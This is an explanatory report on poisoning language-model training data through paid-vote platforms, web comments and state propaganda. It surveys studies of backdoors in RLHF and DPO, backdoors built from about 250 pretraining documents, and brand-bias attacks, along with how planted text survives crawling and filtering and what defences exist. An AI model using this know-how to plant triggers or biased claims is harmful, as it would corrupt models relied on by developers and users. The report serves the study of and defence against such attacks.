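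A hundred Sybil accounts sharing one small stake can beat a threshold based on the number of votes, though they add hardly any payout. A single vote from a seller with borrowed stake can add a large payout but only one vote. Requiring both a minimum number of votes and a minimum payout would stop the simplest attempts. Under a relative rule like the one in *TuringAdvice*, which drops replies that score below a tenth of the top score, buying votes for one reply can push honest replies out of the dataset.

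### A fake that pays for itself

A Steemit payout may be no more trustworthy than a free vote, because authors who buy votes can recover some or all of the money. Directing $20 to a post takes a large stake, which someone has to buy or borrow, whereas an upvote on Reddit takes a click. But Steemit authors receive half of the payout, so a $20 vote returns $10 to the author. The author loses nothing if the vote costs $10 or less, and loses only $2 if it costs $12. A fake Reddit vote may cost less, but none of the money automatically comes back.

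An expensive signal separates good work from bad when faking it costs more than earning it honestly, or when only good work recovers the cost. Here good and bad writers pay the same price and get the same refund. The main exception is the risk of downvotes, which can cancel the payout so that the buyer doesn't recover the money. That risk should be greater for obvious junk, so a payout that remains after downvoting is some evidence of quality, though weaker on a platform where few people downvote.

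### Bad ratings in fine-tuning

Ratings affect a model more directly in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest rater who marked harmful replies as better when the prompt contained a chosen trigger. Mislabelling 0.5 percent of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, cut a reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73 to about 43 percent. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall, so a routine test would have missed the damage.

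The backdoor reached the finished language model only when about 5 percent of the comparisons were poisoned, or 3 percent if the attack covered a single topic or the final stage of training ran twice. Rando and Tramèr thought 5 percent might be impractical for a real attacker, even though they assumed nobody checked the labels.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, may be easier to poison. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which poisoning 0.5 percent of the data was enough to plant a backdoor in a DPO-trained model.

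More recent work has looked for more efficient attacks. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that an attacker can sometimes produce the same reward model with fewer reversed labels. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), earlier theory suggests that attackers who can only add new comparisons may need a large number of them. On a platform with votes, an attacker could add comparisons by writing new replies, or reverse a label without writing anything by buying enough votes for the worse of two existing replies.

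### One user's upvotes

Chatbot companies also collect ratings from the public. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (*LLM Hypnosis*, 2025) tested whether one user could plant false claims in a model just by prompting it and rating its answers. They mixed this user's ratings with ordinary feedback and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result.

| What the user promoted | Type of test | Poisoned training examples | Rate of bad answers |
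|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%, up from 34% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 100, plus 10,000 clean ones | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| False claims | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

The multiple-choice results are striking, and the model's general test scores barely changed. But the false claims mostly didn't appear in answers to open questions, which are what people usually ask chatbots. Even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. Insecure code was much easier to promote, perhaps because the model could already write it.

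Hillel and colleagues' figures don't support their description of the effects under DPO as comparable. The model chose the false claim in about 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and produced it in 5 percent of open answers. Hillel and colleagues also conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, whereas Rando and Tramèr's results suggested that the share matters more. Both could be right, because the two studies used different training methods and attacks.

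An attacker has more control on a platform where people post their own text than in a chatbot. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, the user could rate only what the model wrote, but someone on Steemit can write a reply and buy votes for it. In the test closest to this situation, the researchers put their own false answers straight into the training data, as 10 percent of 2,000 examples. The model then chose the false claim in 97 percent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 percent of open answers. This test is a better guide to what might happen if a developer built a small preference set from a platform's posts and votes, but an attacker would have to do far more work to supply 10 percent of a large set.

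### What builders can do instead

Ignoring votes is the simplest response, but it discards readers' judgement, which is most useful when two answers are equally fluent but only one solved the reader's problem. In a *DataComp-LM* test with a smaller model, filtering by another measure of popularity, based on links between pages, made the training set worse. Keeping the top 20 percent of pages by that measure gave a score of 26.1, against 27.5 without the extra filter and 30.2 with the text classifier. Votes differ from links, though, because they can reflect what people thought after reading. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which compared chatbots' advice with Reddit users' advice, used votes as "a usable signal of perceived quality" to choose the best human answers.

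Discounting paid votes keeps more information than deleting the posts that received them. A blockchain records each voter's stake, so a builder can subtract the estimated value of a bought vote and apply the threshold to what remains. In the invented example with a $9 threshold, doing this for 80 percent of the promoted posts would leave 180 that passed only because of payment, or 15.3 percent of those kept. Deleting every post with a detected purchase would be simpler, but it would remove 80 posts that deserved to pass. Neither approach catches payments made elsewhere. Subtraction also misses any free votes that a post received because bought votes had made it more visible.

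Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tried a defence for fine-tuning that doesn't need to identify the bad labels. It removes the comparisons that would change training most if someone had reversed them. They tested it on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences after reversing 30 percent of the labels, a deliberately severe attack. They measured how far each model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean labels (zero means identical). When the attacker had reversed the most influential labels, the defence reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018.

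The defence removed 48,000 comparisons, many of which would be honest in a real dataset. Against an attacker who chose labels to steer the model towards a particular result, removing comparisons reduced the distance by only 9.3 percent compared with a similar method that kept all the data. When the attacker reversed fewer than 20 percent of the labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. Yang, Xu and Lai also used a much simpler model than a chatbot. Their guarantee requires the builder to know the maximum number of bad labels, which is hard to determine on an open platform.

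Scoring the text itself avoids the vote market and works on pages that nobody has voted on, but the scores can be badly wrong. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that many texts given a 0 percent chance of being good by a classifier trained on ELI5 and OpenHermes were well written and informative, while many given a 100 percent chance were noise or nonsense. This is partly because the training examples label all ordinary web pages as poor, so the classifier may penalise a good page for resembling them. The classifier also cannot check facts.

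## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering

A planted post may never reach a quality filter, because a crawler may miss the page or extraction software may discard the text.

### Are these platforms in training data?

Steemit was in at least one widely used corpus, Google's C4, which comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4 kept English pages with at least five sentences, dropped very short lines, and excluded any page containing a word from a banned list. Of the snapshot's 1.1 billion English documents, 365 million remained, with 156 billion tokens.

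In 2023 the Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI ranked the websites in C4 by number of text tokens. CryptoSlate's *Top AI dataset pulls data from BitcoinTalk, Steemit, and U.S. SEC* reported that the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission came 39th, with 36 million tokens, and the Bitcoin forum bitcointalk.org came 780th, with 6.1 million, or 0.004 percent of the dataset. Steemit.com came 594th. The article gives no token count for it, but its rank implies a share between 0.004 and 0.02 percent. The C4 snapshot dates from four months before Steemit changed its reward rules, so some of the Steemit posts in it had probably received bought votes.

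The site ipfs.io ranked much higher, at 16th. It gives access to IPFS, a network for sharing files of any kind, so its rank doesn't show how much cryptocurrency content C4 contained.

No similar ranking of these sites seems to exist for Dolma 3 or for FineWeb, another large open corpus built from Common Crawl. Common Crawl's own page counts offer a rough guide. Its December 2025 crawl included 219,054 pages from the news site Cointelegraph. Steemit, Hive, Bitcointalk and IPFS each had fewer than 93,500, or less than 0.005 percent of the total. These are counts of pages, so they aren't directly comparable with C4's shares of text tokens, and they exclude copies of the same posts on other domains. Anyone can get exact counts for each domain in the April 2026 crawl, without downloading it, by following instructions from Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

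Many posts never enter a crawl. Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts, an average of about 46 pages per host. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), the crawler favours domains that other sites often link to, which puts small platforms at a disadvantage. But Facebook and the New York Times block the crawler from most or all of their pages, and as large publishers withdraw, the sites that stay open make up more of the crawl. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) suggests that uneven blocking may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised sites.

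Builders can get posts from an open network without crawling it by using a ready-made copy, such as Farcaster's daily snapshot. Such a copy can include posts that no crawler has found, so an attacker who expects builders to use one doesn't need links or high search rankings for the planted posts.

### The chance that a comment gets through

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimate how much planted text would reach a corpus. They consider an attacker who knows little about the developer's methods and can only leave comments on other people's websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

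chance of inclusion = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability applies only to the pages that passed the step before it.

To estimate how many pages accept outside text, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from the December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system. They found comments on 3.4 percent, or about 6,200 pages.

The researchers tested extraction on saved copies of pages to avoid harming real websites. They replaced existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in total, then ran the extraction software used for Dolma 3. The software kept the planted text 71.9 percent of the time.

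The researchers then applied Dolma 3's filters to whole pages. Rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses let through 28.8 percent of the pages. Of those, 40.4 percent passed a test for English, and 47.1 percent of the remainder passed the quality classifier, so 5.5 percent of the pages passed all three steps. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because two pages with the same comment are still different if their articles are different.

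The final estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent.

The planted text had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5 percent of the time and pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, which Graf and colleagues found was not a significant difference. A short comment is a small part of a page, so whether the page passes depends mostly on the article around it, and a poisoned comment can get into a corpus because someone else's article is good.

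### What 0.13 percent means for an attacker

If the pages an attacker tries are a random sample of the crawl, each has a 0.13 percent chance of inclusion. Graf and colleagues set a target of 250 documents because an earlier experiment planted a backdoor with about that many. Dividing 250 by the chance of inclusion gives about 186,000 pages that the attacker would have to try.

Only about 6,300 of the 186,000 pages would accept a comment, and the attacker would skip the rest on seeing that they didn't. The attacker would therefore have to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the corpus. One person with automated software could do that, and many websites already receive much more spam.

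Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent of documents. To poison that much, an attacker would have to post on all of the roughly 74 million pages in the crawl that allow comments, far more than a realistic campaign would use.

The 3.4 percent figure is uncertain because it seems inconsistent with a count in an appendix. The appendix lists 372,883 pages with comment systems in 100 crawl files, of which 84,429, or 23 percent, allow comments without an account. If the same share applied to the main sample, the chance of inclusion without an account would fall to 0.03 percent, and the attacker would need to try more than 800,000 pages. But judging by the February 2026 release, 100 crawl files normally hold about 2.1 million pages. Pages that allow comments without an account would then alone make up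 4 percent of the crawl, more than the 3.4 percent reported for all pages with comments, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The formula omits some obstacles. The researchers took their pages from an existing crawl, so they didn't estimate the chance that a crawler visits a page, or returns to it after the attacker has commented. They also didn't test whether spam filters or moderators would remove the comments, which they acknowledge could reduce the attacker's real opportunity. They used only one set of filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

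### When the author writes the whole post

Anyone with an account can publish on a platform that pays for posts, without having to find a page that accepts comments, so the first probability is close to 1. Multiplying the other two gives about 4 percent, roughly thirty times the estimate for comments.

The table shows how the result depends on the route into the corpus. It is only an illustration, because the filter rates come from pages with comments and the one-in-ten crawling rate is invented.

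| Route | Accepts text | Collected | Survives extraction | Passes filters | Chance of inclusion | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a page in the crawl | 3.4% | 100% | 71.9% | 5.5% | 0.13% | 186,000 |
| Own post, always crawled | 100% | 100% | 71.9% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 6,300 |
| Own post, crawled one time in ten | 100% | 10% | 71.9% | 5.5% | 0.40% | 63,000 |
| Own English post, copied from a node | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 1,800 |

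The last row assumes that an English post always passes the language test, so only the other two filters apply (0.288 × 0.471). It also assumes that posts from a node need no extraction.

The thirtyfold difference overstates the advantage of an open platform, because an attacker in the first row would also end up posting 6,300 comments. Writing posts on an open platform mainly saves the attacker the effort of finding suitable pages.

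The real rates could be higher or lower than these. The article above a comment helps it pass the filters, whereas a Steemit post has to pass mostly on its own. A long, fluent post might do better than the average web page, since many pages are shops or lists of links. A one-line Farcaster reply would probably fail any minimum-length filter, unless the dataset builder joined the replies in a thread into one document.

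Deduplication would also matter more for posts than for comments. An attacker can leave the same comment on 250 articles, but deduplication may reduce 250 copies of the same post to one document unless a chatbot has reworded them.

A builder can also exclude an entire platform by adding its address to a blocklist, which is much easier than removing comments from thousands of unrelated sites. The builder would lose little data if the platform supplies less than 0.005 percent of the crawl. Small platforms are easy to poison, but a builder who thinks of blocking them can do so easily.

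### Why advertisements don't get through

Advertisers can also pay for millions of text placements on pages they don't own. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in the same crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the JavaScript that fetches the advertisement.

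Some other crawlers run JavaScript, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots then filled, but 75.9 percent of them used a frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the rest of the page. Another 5.6 percent contained text in the page itself. All of that text was either Google's suggested search topics or stray code, and none came from an advertiser.

JavaScript could also keep a social network's posts out of a crawl. If the platform's website uses it to load posts, Common Crawl will save an empty page. A copy of the network's data from a node would still contain all the posts.

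### Rewriting removes triggers but keeps claims

Some builders have a language model rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training. To test whether this removes poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed all the filters and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages tested | What survived |
|---|---|---|
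| A trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by the question repeated word for word | 310 | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | 300 | Trigger 6.7%, answer 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than its rival | 300 | 65.3% |

A backdoor needs its trigger, which is usually an odd string that a paraphrasing model drops or corrects, so paraphrasing looks like a fairly good defence against backdoors of this kind. It does much less against ordinary claims, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. For example, one test claim was that Citroën makes better cars than Renault, and a faithful paraphrase will still recommend Citroën.

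Most text that people might plant on a platform that pays for posts resembles the Citroën example. Someone promoting a coin wants future chatbots to praise it in answer to ordinary questions, which requires no trigger. Using the 4 percent from the illustration, about 2.6 percent of such posts would keep their claim through both filtering and rewriting. The rewriting might even improve the prose of a clumsy advertisement. However, the model in this experiment was told only to paraphrase, and a builder could instead tell it to leave out promotion or doubtful claims.

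### Defences in the pipeline

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how builders process pages, but don't test any of them.

Extraction software could remove comments or filter them separately under stricter rules. This would directly address the reported weakness, since a comment would no longer pass the filter because of the article it appears under. Removing all comments would also discard corrections and useful answers. Handling comments separately would do little on Steemit or Farcaster, where the planted text can be the post itself.

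Builders could also give less weight to pages from sources where anyone can post without an account. Farcaster and Steemit require accounts, so a rule based only on logins would class them as safe. For these platforms, the rule would work better if it also used the price of an account and the account's spam label or score.

The remaining proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added text as riskier. This makes sense for an article from 2015 that gains a comment recommending a vaccine brand. On a social network nearly everything is new, so the comparison would flag ordinary posts too. A builder could instead wait some months before using a post, which would give other users time to report the account, but a patient attacker would post earlier to allow for the delay.

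Website owners can help keep out planted text by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and removing repetitive comments. Of the pages with comment systems, 85.2 percent used WordPress, so better default settings in WordPress could protect many of those pages.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose builders filtered training data by subject as well as by source. They applied extra filters to Russian-language text because of Russian state propaganda. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on some topics, so web text on those topics would mostly repeat the state's position. This approach requires builders to decide in advance which topics are distorted. It also risks removing what little Russians who disagree with their government have written on those topics.

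### Search results and trained weights

Planted text can affect a chatbot's answers without entering its training data. Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question and add the pages they find to the model's input, which is called retrieval. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the effect ends when the page disappears or the operator blocks the site.

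Training on a page changes the model's weights, so the page can affect answers long after its author has deleted it, even with search switched off. Further training can weaken this effect, but removing it is difficult.

Reports about "poisoned" chatbots often don't distinguish between false text a model was trained on and false text it retrieved through search. In June 2026, posts on a Reddit forum about data poisoning falsely claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) says the model had absorbed the information. Retrieval is much more likely, because the summary draws on current search results and the claim later disappeared.

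The posts were absurd (one gave the vice president's age as 205), so the episode shows how little checking goes into some search summaries. AdNews calls the forum r/poison and says it gained 46,000 followers within eight months. A Reddit spokesperson called it r/poisonai and said the company had taken no action because the forum was clearly satire. Leaving satire up may be reasonable for human readers, but it means model builders can't rely on Reddit's moderators to remove such posts before a crawl.

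Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, aims to damage models through their training data. It asks website owners to add hidden links that lead crawlers to faulty code. Its organisers say that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and some reportedly work for large AI companies. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, notes that it is unclear how many sites will take part or how easily AI companies can filter out the code. Nobody has reported a measured effect on a model. Since website owners volunteer their own pages, the first probability in HALFLIFE is no obstacle, and the outcome depends on crawling and filtering.

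Governments have paid for similar efforts. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes how an advertising firm, which received nearly $1 million from the Israeli government through subcontracts, set up a website for a fake American think tank. In nine days the site published about a hundred reports totalling more than half a million words, apparently to make chatbots argue for Israel. The column warns that whatever a chatbot takes in becomes part of its training data, but a page it reads to answer a question becomes training data only if the company includes that page in a later training run. The column cites no test of whether the site changed any model.

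### Russian and Chinese propaganda

The best-known campaign aimed at chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to investigations cited in *TildeOpen LLM*. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and others repeated Russian propaganda. heise online's *Poisoning training data* reported that the network is meant to influence both training data and live searches. If a chatbot can search the web, a false answer doesn't show whether the propaganda reached it through training or search. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, counted how often chatbots cite state-aligned media, which measures retrieval but not the effect on training.

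*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for articles from the Pravda network. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000. That is still a tiny fraction of the archive, which adds about two billion pages a month. DFRLab expects the articles to skew future models, especially on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It could not test this because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, was trained on text up to December 2023, before most of the articles appeared.

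DFRLab tested older propaganda by giving the model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether the model continued with the original text. This method works best on a base model, which has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Because the test involves no search, a long word-for-word match is good evidence that the text was in the training data.

| Source | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
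|---|---|---|
| One article from the Russian broadcaster RT about Ukrainian "biolabs" | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Glassbridge, a network of sites spreading Chinese state media | Empty pages in spot checks | Not reproduced |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release | Readable text | Almost word for word |

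Like advertisements, the Glassbridge sites' articles did not survive crawling because they load with JavaScript. Press releases on the same network did survive, and the model could supply phone numbers from some of them.

The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab correctly concludes that a page in Common Crawl won't necessarily end up in a model's training data, and Meta's filters may have removed these pages. But models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly text that appears many times. Llama may have trained on some of the 10,000 pages without being able to reproduce them, and could still have picked up their general slant.

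### Evidence that state media changed models

In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence about trained weights. They assembled about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or selected, then searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, about 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword.

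The researchers then took 20-word phrases typical of this material and gave commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the corpus. This evidence is indirect because the companies don't publish their training data, but the result would be hard to explain if the models had never trained on such text.

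Waight and colleagues tested the effect by further pretraining a smaller open model, Llama 2 13B, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. The original model had been trained on little Chinese text, and the new articles came at the end of its training, so the same number would probably have less effect if mixed into a large corpus from the start.

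A wider comparison of 37 countries found that models answered more favourably about governments with tighter control of the media when asked in the local language. This is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues say none of their studies is decisive on its own. They think the influence so far has been unintentional, with China's government writing for Chinese readers and AI companies collecting the text because it was free and plentiful. If so, it isn't data poisoning in the strict sense.

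Smaller languages may be more exposed to planted text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb corpora, and in Uyghur they made up 17.8 percent of the web text. A campaign too small to matter in English could dominate the online text of a language that has little of it. Posts from a platform that pays for them could do the same if the platform became popular among speakers of such a language. They could also dominate the text on a narrow subject that few other people write about, such as a new coin.

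Only 12 percent of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of official outlets would leave in the other 88 percent. Similarly, blocking steemit.com would miss the copies of older posts on Hive.

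## How few poisoned documents change a model

Planted text that gets through crawling and filtering is still a tiny part of a corpus. But experiments published since late 2025 suggest that an attacker can train some behaviours into a model with a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however large the corpus is. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a share of the training text. If attackers did need a fixed share, large models would be hard to poison.

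### The older assumption

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison in a pretraining corpus could outlast the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and safe answers and applied direct preference optimization (DPO).

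| Behaviour the poison taught | Trigger needed | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Survived |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Preferring one product, or getting a factual comparison wrong | No | Survived |

The safety training may have removed the harmful compliance because it taught the models to refuse the same kind of request that the poison taught them to answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their briefly trained models weren't capable enough to learn such a complicated behaviour properly. Even after safety training, the trigger still often made these models ramble incoherently.

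The researchers tried lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish backdoor, which still clearly worked when 0.001 percent of the text tokens were poisoned, or 1 million out of 100 billion.

If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training text, large models are well protected. Poisoning 0.1 percent of a trillion text tokens takes a billion text tokens of planted material. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so 0.001 percent always meant the same million text tokens. Their results couldn't show whether the share or the amount of poisoned text mattered.

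### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents the same as the corpus grew. They pretrained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

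The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each one began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the models' output with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

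With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 text tokens, which gives the following poison rates.

| Model | Text tokens in the corpus | Share of text tokens poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual text | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
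| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The rate is more than 40 times lower at the bottom of the table than at the top, but the attack works equally well. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 percent of the largest corpus would have to plant about 155,000 documents of this length instead of 250.

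The two studies' results are fairly consistent when compared by the amount of poisoned text rather than its share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack was clearly effective at 1 million text tokens but not at 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack worked at 420,000 tokens and failed at 168,000 (100 documents).

Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they continued training from a halfway checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned training samples from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

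The number of poisoned samples needed can differ from 250, depending on the behaviour and how the samples are arranged in training. When whole batches consisted of poisoned samples, Pythia needed about four batches, or roughly 4,100 samples, to learn the switch reliably. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch, and the researchers suspect that it must do so a certain number of times to learn a backdoor. Posts scattered across a web corpus would end up in different batches, which would help an attacker.

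### Fine-tuning follows the same pattern

Souly and colleagues next fine-tuned Meta's small chatbot model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless three Latin-sounding words followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In one run with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, the model complied with 96 percent of the harmful requests that included the three words and refused all the others.

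GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned to switch to German after training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, again at every dataset size. The attack's success also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the model's parameters. With 1,000 training examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. The developer sets this rate, so an attacker can only guess how many poisoned examples will be enough.

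The researchers fitted a curve to the GPT-3.5-turbo results:

success rate = (2 ÷ *n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, increasing a dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80 percent success rate by only about 17 percent. With the constants rounded as printed, the formula gives lower counts than the experiments did, so it predicts the trend better than the actual number.

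These results agree with Hillel and colleagues' finding on chatbot ratings. Rando and Tramèr's reward-model attack is an exception, perhaps because honest raters judging similar conversations contradict the dishonest rater.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Most people use a model only after further training, so a backdoor that disappears at that stage is of little use to an attacker. The evidence on whether backdoors survive this training is mixed. Souly and colleagues didn't turn their 72 gibberish models into chatbots, but they tested how long their other backdoors lasted.

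When Pythia's pretraining continued on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. The speed depended on how the poison was mixed into the earlier training, but there were too few runs to explain why. Fine-tuning on clean examples was more effective at removing a backdoor. After Llama had trained on 100,000 of them, its backdoor almost never worked, no matter how many poisoned examples had come before.

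The researchers also fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 2,000 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in Pythia, and 100 cut it to below 30 percent in GPT-3.5-turbo. This test favours the defender, because every example contradicts the exact behaviour the attacker planted. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't write such examples unless the behaviour is one that any developer would train against, such as helping with crimes.

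Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived ordinary chatbot training, which contains no examples with the trigger and so nothing that contradicts the backdoor. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which backdoors in a Claude model survived standard safety training, particularly when the model was large. Researchers installed those backdoors by fine-tuning, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about planted web text.

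A backdoor seems most likely to last when later training doesn't address the behaviour it triggers. Developers would therefore be fairly well protected against harmful compliance, which they train against heavily, but less protected against odd behaviours that nobody thought to test for.

### Shifting an opinion about a brand

Promoters on a platform that pays for posts are more likely to want a model to praise a coin than to produce gibberish after a secret phrase. The training experiments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* are closer to that aim. Graf and colleagues wrote short questions and answers favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed these passages into filtered web text and pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on it.

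To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model pairs of answers that were identical except that the brand names were swapped. The score is how often the model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's brand. A model with no bias towards either brand would score about 50 percent.

These are the results for the largest model, averaged over the three pairs of brands:

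| Share of text tokens poisoned | After pretraining | Change from clean model | After instruction tuning | Change from clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | – | 51.3% | – |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | +11.2 points | 53.6% | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | +18.7 points | 54.6% | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | +19.0 points | 54.0% | +2.6 points |

The poison had a clear effect before instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of how to answer requests), but little of that effect remained afterwards. With only 20 test comparisons for each pair of brands, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. The highest poison rate also no longer had the largest effect, which is another reason to suspect the remaining differences.

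Larger models lost more of the bias after instruction tuning. The smallest kept about 40 percent of the shift, but the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The format most like an ordinary post left out the labels that made the passages look like a conversation. When Graf and colleagues used this format, the largest model's preference still rose by 18.2 points in pretraining but disappeared entirely after instruction tuning.

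Graf and colleagues report poison as a share of training data, but their results can also be compared by the amount of poison. They trained each model on about 40 text tokens per parameter, so a model at one poison rate was trained on roughly as much poison as a model about ten times larger at a tenth of that rate.

| Poisoned text tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000–284,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 points | 709 million parameters, 0.001%: +11.1 points |
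| 520,000–600,000 | 150 million parameters, 0.01%: +16.0 points | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001%: +11.2 points |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65 million parameters, 0.1%: +18.6 points | 709 million parameters, 0.01%: +17.6 points |
| 5.2–6.0 million | 150 million parameters, 0.1%: +20.1 points | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.01%: +18.7 points |

In three of the four rows, the two models shifted by nearly the same amount despite the tenfold difference in rate. The comparison is rough, and the effect seems to level off at about 20 points, which makes the last two rows look more alike. Still, it suggests that for opinions too, the number of planted passages may matter more than their share, at least before instruction tuning.

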